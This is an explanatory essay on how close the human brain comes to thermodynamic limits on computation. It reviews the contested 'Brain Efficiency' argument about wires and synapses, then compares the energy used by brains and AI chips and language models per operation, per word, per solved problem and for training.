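Neither Riedel nor Kaplan, both physicists, thinks the brain comes anywhere near the thermodynamic limit on computation. Riedel notes that most of what happens in the brain, such as maintaining cells, produces entropy without contributing to computation. Kaplan compares the calculation to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election from the population of the world, which gives a correct upper limit but one far too high to describe what happens. Wolpert also told Open Philanthropy that estimates made this way would be substantially too high.

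The same caution applies to single neurons. Street (2020), in *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential*, questions the common assumption that a spike carries at most one bit, and uses Landauer's principle to calculate an upper limit. Lennie's figure for the energy of a human spike would allow about 7 × 10^10 bits. This number is the table's multiple of the Landauer bound restated as bits, and it isn't evidence that a spike carries even a hundred bits.

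Kaplan still finds the ceiling useful for countering the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. The brain could get near the ceiling only if most of its computation happened inside neurons without showing up in the signals between them. He finds this implausible because neurons are similar across species, including simple animals that have very few. Carlsmith's own report for Open Philanthropy concludes that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance, given the right software. The ceiling is about seven million times higher, although Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument for it conclusive.

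### Proteins come much closer

Some of the machinery inside cells works far nearer the bound. Ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Kempes and colleagues treat this as writing a string in a 20-letter alphabet. If all 20 amino acids are equally available, choosing the right one reduces 20 possibilities to one, so the minimum energy is

kT ln 20 = 1.24 × 10^-20 joules

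at about room temperature. A ribosome uses four ATP molecules for each amino acid, or 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, which is about 26 times the minimum. Copying DNA takes 12 ATP molecules for each letter of a four-letter alphabet, or 165 times the minimum. For comparison, Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum.

The factor of 26 also depends on leaving out the entropy lost when amino acids drifting through the cell end up in fixed positions. One partial correction for this raises the minimum by 60%, which would put the ribosome at 16 times the minimum. A similar correction for DNA reduces its factor from 165 to about 16. Useful protein synthesis takes over ten times as much energy per amino acid in the smallest bacteria as in the largest, because the smallest use so much of that energy to replace damaged proteins.

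Kempes and colleagues' result for ribosomes shows that warm, wet biological material can process information using only tens of times the thermodynamic minimum energy, so the brain's use of proteins and ATP can't by itself explain why it is much further from that minimum. They don't claim to have shown that evolution selected ribosomes for their efficiency, and most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

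The brain exceeds the thermodynamic minimum mostly because it uses so many ATP molecules per bit. One ATP molecule supplies enough energy to erase about 30 bits at the minimum, but even a spike with no excess sodium uses about 80 million ATP molecules in the local axon of a pyramidal cell. That is more than two billion times the minimum if the spike carries one bit, and still hundreds of millions of times the minimum if it carries five. *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, the abstract of a physics talk, attributes the high energy use of neural signals to the need to overcome random thermal motion.

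## The argument that the brain is near the practical limit for computers

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. This roughly matches the estimates in the previous section. Jacob Cannell rejects the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), relying mostly on calculations from his 2022 post *Brain Efficiency*.

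Cannell's argument uses two small units. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about the energy in one or two molecules of ATP, and the Landauer bound at room temperature is about 0.02 eV. A femtojoule is 10^-15 joules. The argument has four steps:

1. A bit needs an energy of 0.1 to 1 eV, depending on how rarely heat may flip it by accident.
2. A wire turns that much energy into heat for every bit and every nanometre, or about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites. If they carry 10 bits a second, they need 0.1 to 1 watt.
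3. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, with a precision of about 8 bits. Doing this with noisy ions takes about 100,000 of them, at roughly 0.1 eV each. At 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, synapses also need 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

The wiring length is reasonable, since Lennie's figures of 110 millimetres of fibre per cell and 16 billion cells give 1.8 billion metres for the cortex alone. Ten bits a second is probably too high an average for the cortex. If each spike carries about 5 bits, as in the relay cells that Harris and colleagues studied, a cell firing 0.16 to 1 times a second carries 0.8 to 5 bits a second.

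The conclusion also slightly overstates the brain's efficiency, going by Cannell's own numbers. The two minimums add up to 0.2 to 2 watts, so a 10-watt brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum and a 20-watt brain 10 to 100 times. Cannell also takes the brain's size as given. A smaller machine would have shorter wires, and he accepts that the brain may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size.

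### The energy of a reliable bit

A device can store a bit by putting an energy barrier between the state that means 0 and the state that means 1. Random heat occasionally pushes the device over the barrier. If the barrier's height is E, the chance of an error is about

exp(−E / kT).

At room temperature, this error probability is close to 50% for 0.02 eV, about 2% for 0.1 eV and about 10^-17 for 1 eV. *Brain Efficiency* gives 10^-25 for 1 eV. At that rate, a graphics chip with ten billion transistors would make about two errors a month. By the formula above, the same chip would make dozens of errors a second at 1 eV, and would need about 1.5 eV to reach an error rate of 10^-25. This raises the bit energy by only half, so it doesn't affect the rest of the argument much.

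*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, raises the more serious objection. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the energy that goes into the barrier doesn't have to become heat. A chip stores a 1 as electric charge on a small piece of metal and erases it by connecting the metal to ground, which turns all of the stored energy into heat. A circuit that lowered the voltage gradually could return most of that energy to the power supply. Only the Landauer minimum of about 0.02 eV has to become heat, however reliable the bit is, so 1 eV overstates the heat required by a factor of about 50.

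DaemonicSigil adds that one of Cannell's sources, a paper by Michael Frank, makes the same distinction. Frank assumes for one section that erasing a bit wastes all of the bit's energy, and in the next section explains how to recover part of that energy. Cannell replies that every conventional computer does waste all of it, that his other sources derive similar bit energies, and that Frank's next section is about hypothetical reversible computers.

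Cannell doubts that reversible computers will be practical. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), which announced a contest to test his claims, he lists three problems. Reversible computers have to keep their intermediate results, which takes space and time. They let errors build up, whereas an ordinary chip removes noise by erasing at every step. They are also very sensitive to disturbance. Cannell describes the field as essentially one researcher, Frank, and a few students.

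These are good reasons to doubt that reversible computers will arrive soon, but they don't fully answer DaemonicSigil. A machine can recover the energy of a bit without keeping the information in it. It could discard its intermediate results, as conventional computers do, and still lose only a little more than the Landauer minimum for each one if it changed its voltages slowly enough. So 1 eV per bit describes how engineers now build chips, and other irreversible machines could use less.

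### Whether wires have a minimum energy per millimetre

Cannell's second step treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile holds a bit, and passing it to the next tile uses one bit's worth of energy. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so at 1 eV each the total is 160 femtojoules, which Cannell rounds to 100. Wires in real chips use tens to hundreds of femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and one design he cites uses 40. He took this agreement as strong support for the model.

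Steven Byrnes, a physicist who took part in the contest, argues in its published results, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), that a wire doesn't work like a row of tiles. Suppose someone raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different bits, so there are no distinct states to merge and the Landauer bound doesn't apply.

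spxtr, another pseudonymous participant, who works in nanoelectronics, makes a related point. A wire's heat comes from its electrical resistance, and has no fixed connection to the number of bits. A large steady current wastes a lot of energy while carrying no information at all. Engineers can also change the heat per bit by orders of magnitude by using another material or a lower voltage. According to spxtr, the papers behind Cannell's tile model are sound, but they describe ordinary electrical losses and don't derive a minimum from Landauer's principle.

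If the model gave a true minimum for wires, no cable could do better. Ege Erdil, another contestant, suggested checking one, though he doubted that it would break the limit. spxtr then worked out the heat loss for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, in four steps:

1. One watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz. Given the cable's rated losses, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 become heat. (The rating of 10.9 decibels actually leaves 81 milliwatts, but this barely changes the result.)
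2. Random thermal noise in the cable is kT times the bandwidth. At 100°C and 5 gigahertz, this is 2.6 × 10^-11 watts.
3. Shannon's formula gives the greatest possible data rate as bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise), or about 160 billion bits a second.
4. Dividing 0.906 watts by that rate and by 100,000 millimetres gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

This is about 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. Less favourable assumptions don't raise it much. With 100 times as much noise, it rises only to about 0.07 femtojoules, and a cable that loses 50 decibels instead of 10.9 would use less than twice as much energy per bit. A weaker signal greatly reduces the energy per bit, because the heat falls in proportion to the signal's power while the data rate falls much more slowly. With an input of one milliwatt, the same formula gives less than 0.0001 femtojoules.

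Cannell objected that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far more than the calculation gives. That is true, partly because no practical receiver reaches Shannon's limit. In the example, the receiver would have to extract about 32 bits per second from each hertz of bandwidth. But spxtr pointed out that the figures for real equipment include the electronics at both ends of the cable. Cannell himself gave the example of a commercially available 15-metre copper cable that carries 40 billion bits per second on half a watt. Even with the electronics included, it uses 0.8 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a twelfth of the supposed minimum.

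The copper tracks on a circuit board are more like the wires inside a chip than thick cables are, and the figures in Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* allow a similar check. A one-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a typical pair of tracks. At 112 billion bits a second, the rate of a link shown in the article, that is about 90 femtojoules per bit. Even if tracks ten centimetres long turned all of that energy into heat, they would use 0.9 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

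Cannell replies that he never meant the figure to cover every kind of wire. The original essay exempts optical links and superconductors, and he later called the word "fundamental" there regrettable. He argues that designers must trade energy against space, because sending signals through something larger can save energy, but a chip has no room for a thick cable between every pair of transistors. For thicker wires, he also replaced the one-nanometre tile with the distance an electron travels between collisions, which is tens of nanometres in copper. This gives about one femtojoule per bit per millimetre, close to the figures for real cables.

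The trade-off between size and energy is real, but the new tile length is hard to justify. Byrnes points out that the electrons in a wire affect the signal only through the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance. Two wires that match on all three would use the same energy per bit, even if their electrons travelled very different distances between collisions. Matching the data is also weaker evidence for a model that needs a new length for each kind of wire.

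### Why axons and chip wires use similar energy

Cannell's best remaining evidence for a limit is that evolution and engineers arrived at similar energy use per bit per millimetre with completely different materials. The figures given earlier for pyramidal cells support this similarity. A spike with no excess sodium uses 80 million ATP molecules to travel through 40 millimetres of axon, or about 200 femtojoules per millimetre. If the spike carries 5 bits, that is 40 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the same as the chip design he cites.

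Ordinary electronics can explain this without tiles. Charging a wire from a fixed supply takes an energy of

capacitance × voltage².

spxtr quotes a measured capacitance of 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre for the wires in one generation of Intel chips. Charging a millimetre of such wire takes 150 femtojoules at 1 volt and about 38 at half a volt. The membrane of an axon 0.3 micrometres wide has about 60 times as much capacitance per millimetre. But a spike changes the voltage by only 0.1 volts, so the same formula gives 94 femtojoules. The similarity comes from a large capacitance and a small voltage in one case, and a small capacitance and a larger voltage in the other.

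Both voltages may be well above zero for the same reason. Transistors and ion channels are switches that respond to voltage, and neither works reliably if the change in voltage is too small compared with the effects of heat. Byrnes argues that this requirement sets the energy used by chip wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but less than one millivolt would be enough for a signal to stand out from the noise in the wire. Chips use the transistor's voltage in the wires too. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, the wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than they need to carry the signal.

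Engineers could remove this waste by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or by inventing a switch that works at a few millivolts. Byrnes says that some of these ideas have worked in the lab, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips any time soon. If he is right, Cannell's range describes today's chip wires well and may continue to do so for many years. It would then be a practical limit only in the weakest sense, because it depends on a particular kind of switch.

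Myelinated axons are below the range. Cannell himself puts their energy use at about 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, based on an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Myelin lowers the axon's capacitance, as a thick layer of insulation would for any wire, and the tile model does not obviously account for this.

### Whether a synapse does eight-bit multiplication

In the simplest artificial neural networks, each connection multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight, and the receiving unit adds up the results. Cannell assumes that a synapse does roughly the same thing with ions. Because each ion crosses the membrane partly at random, a synapse needs many of them to represent a number precisely.

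Suppose that N ions take part and each has a probability α of being in the wrong place. The precision in bits is the logarithm of the number of possible counts, minus the uncertainty due to noise:

bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe × N × α(1 − α)).

At the brain's voltage of about 70 millivolts, α is about 0.06. The product 2πe × α(1 − α) is then almost exactly 1, and the formula simplifies to

bits ≈ ½ log₂ N.

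So each extra bit of precision needs four times as many ions. Eight bits need 2^16 ions, or about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. *Brain Efficiency* notes that this matches the number of ions that flow into the receiving cell in a typical synaptic event.

Lennie's energy budget can be used to test how close real synapses come to the minimum energy from Cannell's formula. Dividing the receiving cells' share of each spike's energy by the number of synapses that release transmitter gives roughly 140,000 ATP molecules, or 1.4 × 10^-14 joules, per release. The table compares this with the minimum at several levels of precision.

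| Precision | Ions needed | Minimum energy (eV) | Real synaptic event, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,000 | 15 |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 94 | 900 |
| 4 bits | 256 | 23 | 4,000 |
| 3 bits | 64 | 6 | 15,000 |

If a synapse does an 8-bit multiplication, Cannell's claim holds up well, since a synaptic event uses only about 15 times the minimum energy. If 4 bits would be enough, it uses more than 1,000 times the minimum.

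The evidence for 8 bits is weak. *Brain Efficiency* cites research in which artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, and measurements of synapses in the hippocampus that suggest about 5 bits. Cannell argues that the average energy depends mostly on the most precise synapses, because energy rises steeply with precision. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument requires a substantial share of synapses to be much more precise than the measured ones.

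In the discussion of the contest announcement, Cannell wrote that storing a weight takes about 8 bits, because learning consists of many small and noisy adjustments, but that a network can round the weight to 4 bits or fewer when it processes a signal. This distinction undermines the energy estimate, because the ions that cross the membrane during a synaptic event are part of processing the signal. The synapse's size and chemistry store its strength and don't have to be rebuilt each time. By his own account, the relevant row of the table may therefore be the one for 4 bits.

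Synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter, which is an even bigger problem for the 8-bit figure. If a synapse fails at random half the time, each spike releases either one packet or nothing. Averaging its output to a precision of one part in 256 would then take about 65,000 spikes, or most of a day at one spike a second. The synapse's strength might well be precise to 8 bits over that period, but no single spike could transmit it that precisely.

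### Digital multiplication

DaemonicSigil also objects that even if synapses do need 8 bits, physics doesn't require a multiplier to represent numbers with ions in bulk, as the brain does. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase all 16 input bits for at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than 6,000 eV. Analog noise might be useful to the brain, but that wouldn't raise the minimum, because taking in random bits from the surroundings can supply a little energy rather than use it.

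Cannell called this comparison nonsense because it ignores how a real multiplier is built. By his estimate, a digital circuit for 8-bit multiplication needs at least 10,000 transistors and about ten wire segments per transistor. If every segment uses 1 eV, one multiplication takes 100,000 eV or more, much more than the analog synapse uses. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of ions an analog device needs, while a digital multiplier grows much more slowly. He therefore expects analog devices to use less energy at low precision and digital ones at high precision, with the crossover near 8 bits.

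The two sides are again describing different limits. The figure of 0.32 eV is for a machine that recovers nearly all the energy it uses, and nobody has a design for one that could replace a synapse. The figure of 100,000 eV depends on the tile model's energy for each piece of wire, which was the weakest premise. A designer who has to use today's kind of transistor would have good reason to copy the synapse, and several companies are trying to build analog chips that do this.

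### Whether the ions do useful work

Yudkowsky asked how the result could be right. Each spike involves around 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and thousands of ions, and none of the steps is reversible. He argued that such a process could hardly be within a factor of 1,000 of the most efficient one possible at body temperature.

Cannell replied that the ions make the signal precise, and that anyone who thinks a synapse handles only a single bit will see them as waste. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain why the job needs 10,000-fold redundancy. They never resolved the point, which depends on how sensitive the receiving cell is to the number of ions. If one more ion in a thousand changes what the cell does, the ions are carrying information, but if the cell would behave the same with a tenth as many, most of them are redundant.

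An engineer with analog electronics experience made a similar criticism in the same discussion. The engineer argued that Cannell's method would count a synapse as a precise multiplier even if only 4 of its bits were useful and the rest were noise. A digital machine with slightly better precision and fewer redundant synapses might then think much better on the same power. Cannell answered that AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 and then towards 8, and will probably end up near 4. This is a good reply to the worry that low precision makes a brain stupid, but it also weakens the claim that a synapse needs 8 bits.

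Even a perfect multiplier can do unnecessary multiplications, so Cannell argues separately that the brain's circuits are efficient. People can recognise an object in a tenth of a second to a second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the task takes only a dozen to a hundred steps. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early stages that resemble the primary visual cortex, which suggests that their shared design is a good one.

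But a computation that takes few steps doesn't necessarily use little energy. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* describes a method for processing images that takes 1,000 steps in sequence but uses far fewer operations overall. Neurons are too slow for evolution to have used it, but a fast machine could. The argument from the resemblance between brains and artificial networks has a similar weakness. The resemblance shows that two very different searches favoured the same solution among those they tried, but both were searching for ways to do the task with many simple units in parallel.

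### The heat of a faster brain

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at a billion cycles a second, and their signals travel at about half the speed of light, so both figures are around a million times higher for chips than for brains. A signal can therefore travel about ten centimetres in the time between two firings of a neuron at its maximum rate, or in one clock cycle of a chip.

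Cannell thinks the brain is slow mainly because speed takes energy. If a circuit uses the same energy for each operation however fast it runs, its power is proportional to its speed:

| Top rate | Power of a brain-like circuit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cycles a second (the brain) | 10 watts |
| 1 million | 10 kilowatts |
| 1 billion | 10 megawatts |

The brain's low voltages would not by themselves prevent it from running faster. Cannell estimates that transistors running on voltages that low could still switch millions of times a second.

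The arithmetic is sound for a faster copy of the same circuit, but it would not limit a circuit that used less energy per operation. A machine that used a thousandth of the synapse's energy per operation could run 1,000 times faster on the same 10 watts, so the table's conclusion depends on the claims about wires and synapses. The brain's slowness also has a simpler explanation. Faster axons take up much more space, so neurons would be slow even with unlimited energy.

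Cannell also argues that heat keeps the brain from being much smaller. *Brain Efficiency* divides 10 watts by a surface area of 0.01 square metres and calculates that a brain cooled only by radiating heat would be hot enough to boil blood, and that one a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin. This part of the argument fails because the surface area is too small and the formula ignores the blood that carries heat away. A sphere with the volume of a human brain has a surface area of about 0.055 square metres, which in the same formula gives a temperature well below freezing. By Cannell's own reasoning, a smaller brain would also produce less heat, because its wires would be shorter.

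A better argument is that the brain saves energy by keeping memory and processing together. It stores its connection strengths in the synapses, where it uses them, while a graphics chip stores most of them in separate memory a few centimetres away. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits over 3 centimetres, at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, takes 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than synapses. Better wires would reduce the 300 kilowatts, but keeping memory and processing together would still be an advantage.

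### The contest and what is left of the argument

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the contest in April 2023 because he found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't judge the physics. He offered $250 for a serious check of its technical claims, and Cannell contributed to the prize money. The contest drew more than 100 comments. In July, Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr each won $150.

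Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, awarded the prizes for new technical arguments, not for being right, and the whole debate took place on internet forums without peer review. The result is therefore not a scientific ruling. His change of mind is still informative because he had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view. In the results post, he calls himself "much more skeptical" and says that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still finds many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible and important. People were still citing the essay in forum discussions in August 2025.

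Cannell's essay doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If Cannell is right that every synaptic event is an 8-bit multiplication, the thermodynamic minimum is 0.32 eV per event by DaemonicSigil's figure. At 10^14 to 10^15 events a second, a 20-watt brain would use between 400,000 and 4 million times that minimum, so Yudkowsky's figure would still be about right.

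A narrower claim still holds. In a machine with the brain's layout, built with today's kind of transistor and wires as fine and densely packed as a chip's, it would be hard to get the wiring's power use much below 0.1 to 1 watt. Such a machine would also benefit from keeping its memory next to its processing, as the brain does. The claim about synapses is much less secure, because it depends heavily on how much precision a synaptic event needs. If it needs only 5 bits, the minimum power for all the brain's synapses falls from 0.1–1 watt to 0.002–0.02 watts. Measuring how precisely a single synaptic event affects the receiving cell would do more to settle this part of the dispute than further argument about wires.

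## How brains and computers compare on energy

Comparing the brain with existing computers avoids most of the argument about limits, but the result depends heavily on which unit of work, common to both, is used. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares their energy use per operation, per word, per stored bit and for learning. The newest chips use roughly as much energy per operation as the brain, and language models can use less per word. The brain stores far more information per watt and uses far less energy to learn.

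### Energy per operation

To estimate the brain's operations per joule, Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts. This gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. This range reflects only uncertainty about the number of synapses. If the firing rate can also be anywhere from 0.16 to 4 spikes per second, the range widens to between 0.8 and 200 trillion.

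The nearest equivalent of a synaptic event in an artificial neural network is the multiply-accumulate (the "MAC" in the review's title), the multiplication and addition that each connection needs. Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain with 170 accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic. Most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed that figure. If current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic event within about ten years.

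Some chips are already within the brain's range for energy efficiency, according to their makers' specifications. Microsoft's *Maia 200* lists more than 10^16 4-bit operations a second on 750 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives 5 × 10^16 for NVIDIA's Rubin chip, and Sharma gives its power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. NVIDIA also publishes a specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips. Makers count each multiply-add as two operations, so the table halves their figures.

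| System | Number format | Trillions of multiply-accumulates (or synaptic events) per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Olin-Ammentorp) | Spikes | 3.5 to 35 |
| Maia 200 | 8-bit | 3.3 |
| Maia 200 | 4-bit | 6.7 |
| Rubin chip | 4-bit | 11 to 14 |
| 100-megawatt Rubin site | 4-bit | 10 |

A chip reaches these peak rates only if it never has to wait for data. For real workloads, Sharma assumes about 10^12 operations per joule, or half a trillion multiply-accumulates, which is a seventh of the brain's lower figure. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but real programs certainly run well below the peak.

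A synaptic event also differs from a multiply-accumulate. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the synapse has nothing to multiply. The synapse often fails to release transmitter, and its effect depends on timing and on recent activity nearby. Some of these differences make a synaptic event worth less than a multiply-accumulate, and others may make it worth more.

The most important difference is probably that a synapse uses signalling energy only when a spike arrives, while an ordinary artificial network multiplies every input by its weight at every step, even when the input is zero. A chip that imitated the brain by updating every synapse 100 times a second would perform about 140 multiply-accumulates for each synaptic event. If each synaptic event is counted as 140 multiply-accumulates, the brain would be much more energy-efficient than every chip in the table. Most of this advantage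 would disappear if the chip could skip synapses that had received no spike.

Dendrites also complicate the comparison between synapses and weights, because they process signals locally before passing them to the cell body. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, tested whether this makes each connection more powerful. They added simple artificial dendrites to the units of an image-recognition network and reduced the number of units to keep the number of weights the same. The new networks were about as accurate as the original as long as they had at least a quarter as many units. The dendrites therefore reduced the number of signals that had to travel between units, but didn't make each weight more powerful. This is some support for treating one synapse as roughly one weight, though real dendrites are much more complicated.

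### Energy per word

People speak at about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6 joules in that time. It uses 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute and 4 at 300.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olin-Ammentorp took published measurements of the energy per token for 12 models running on NVIDIA processors and doubled them, assuming two tokens per word. This assumption favours the brain, since a common rule of thumb for English is four tokens for every three words. Even so, the models used significantly less energy per word than people.

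Newer measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. They cover the energy use of 46 generative AI models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 processors. One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights). In ordinary conversation it used 0.15 joules per token on a B200. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure.

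This efficiency depends on serving many users at once, which engineers call batching. To produce a token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. If it serves one user, all of that reading yields a single token. If it serves 500 users together, the same reading can yield 500 tokens. Olin-Ammentorp's simple model of this is

energy per token = m + k / b,

where b is the number of users in the batch, k is the energy needed to read the weights once, and m is the energy that each token needs regardless of the batch size. Batching makes the second term small, but it can't reduce the first.

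Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how much energy models use without batching. They ran several models on a server with eight H100s, once with as many requests as it could handle and once with a single request at a time. With single requests, the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power fell by a factor of only 1.5. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, to between 10 and 33 joules depending on the model. That is 20 to 66 joules per word, or 3 to 11 times the 6 joules used by the brain of a human speaker, who also holds only one conversation at a time. These figures are close to a worst case, because a smaller machine would have wasted less energy on one user.

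Batching also helps less as conversations get longer, because each user's text takes up memory that the batch would otherwise use. In Yang and Armour's longest outputs, the last tokens took 2 to 5 times as much energy as the early ones. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a similar effect for long prompts. When replies were 10 tokens long, serving 16 users together reduced the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 for 512-token prompts, but by a factor of only 1.2 for prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

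### Energy per solved problem

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from users, before they answer. When Chung and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B difficult problems with reasoning switched on, it produced about 7,000 tokens and used 2,200 joules per response. Its conversational replies averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules. If the visible answer to a problem is as long as one of those replies, the model uses about 7 joules per visible word, slightly more than a person does.

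Some of that increase comes from the harder task. Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning by running 44 pairs of tests, each pair using the same model and questions. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and typically raised the score by 4.5 percentage points. The score fell in eight pairs, partly because some models ran out of tokens before they reached an answer.

These measurements cover only the processors. Yang and Armour cite figures from Google indicating that host computers, idle machines, and infrastructure such as cooling bring the total to about 1.7 times the processors' energy use. This would raise Qwen's 0.3 joules per word to about 0.5, still well below 6.

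People also think before they speak, so energy per solved problem is a fairer measure than energy per word. Yang and Armour tested models on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Among models that solved at least 80% of the problems, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours (a watt-hour is 3,600 joules). Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, and a 20-watt brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A student who solves ten problems uses 6 watt-hours per correct answer, four times as much as the most efficient of these models and about an eighth as much as the least efficient. Including the 1.7-fold overhead doesn't change the comparison much.

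I think this is the most informative of the comparisons, because it measures finished work.

### Memory

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes) by multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, an estimate of the information in a synapse's size. The largest memory among the 170 accelerators was 0.288 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times smaller. The Rubin chip also has 0.288 terabytes of memory.

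The 100-megawatt site in NVIDIA's specification has 12,000 terabytes of fast memory, or one terabyte for every 8 kilowatts. At that ratio, storing as much information as a brain's synapses do would take between 0.5 and 5 megawatts, which is 25,000 to 250,000 times the brain's power.

Those ratios exaggerate the difference, because most of the site's power goes to calculation and its designers chose the memory for speed. A large hard drive holds about 30 terabytes on less than 10 watts, so two could match the lower estimate of the brain's capacity on about the same power as the brain. But reading all of such a drive takes more than a day, while a Rubin chip can read its whole memory in about 13 milliseconds. The brain can use its large memory immediately on 20 watts, which neither kind of machine can do.

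What the brain gains from this capacity is less clear. The largest model that Yang and Armour tested takes up about 0.4 terabytes, less than a hundredth of the lower estimate for the brain, and such models can answer questions on more subjects than any person can. But people also have to remember how to walk, recognise faces and find their way home. Many synapses may store the same information, and nobody knows how much of the capacity holds anything useful. Bits of storage per watt are therefore a better measure of hardware than of mental ability.

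### Learning

Training a leading language model takes on the order of 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). For human learning, Olin-Ammentorp counts the power used by the whole body, about 100 watts, because people use their bodies to gather what they learn from. Over 25 years this comes to 22 megawatt-hours, about the same as training a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters. A 50-gigawatt-hour training run uses as much energy as about 2,300 people do in their first 25 years.

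This number depends greatly on what is counted. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per word includes the brain's entire 20 watts, because a speaker can't switch off the rest of the brain. But Jamadar and colleagues estimated that a demanding task adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use, so the extra energy for speaking might be as little as 0.3 joules per word. At the other extreme, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts all the energy an average American uses, including transport, heating and electricity, which was about 80,000 kilowatt-hours in 2019.

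| What the human figure includes | Power (watts) | Joules per word | Megawatt-hours in 25 years | People whose first 25 years equal one 50-gigawatt-hour training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for a demanding task | 1 | 0.3 | – | – |
| The whole brain | 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 11,000 |
| The whole body | 100 | 30 | 22 | 2,300 |
| All the energy an American uses | 9,100 | 2,700 | 2,000 | 25 |

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in February 2026 that a count of human energy use should include training. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He included 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He suggested that the fair comparison was the energy needed to answer a question after training, and that AI had "probably" caught up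 with people by that measure.

If a comparison counts the energy used to train a model, it should also count the energy used to raise a person. This makes less difference than Altman implied, though. For someone who learns for 25 years and then works for 40, the years of learning add about 60% to the energy of each piece of work. A model's training can be spread over many more users. In 2025 Altman put the energy of an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so the 50 gigawatt-hours used in training would be enough for about 150 billion queries. Once a model had answered that many, counting its training would only double the energy per query. Training a model takes thousands of times more energy than raising a person, but it may add a similar proportion to the energy of each answer.

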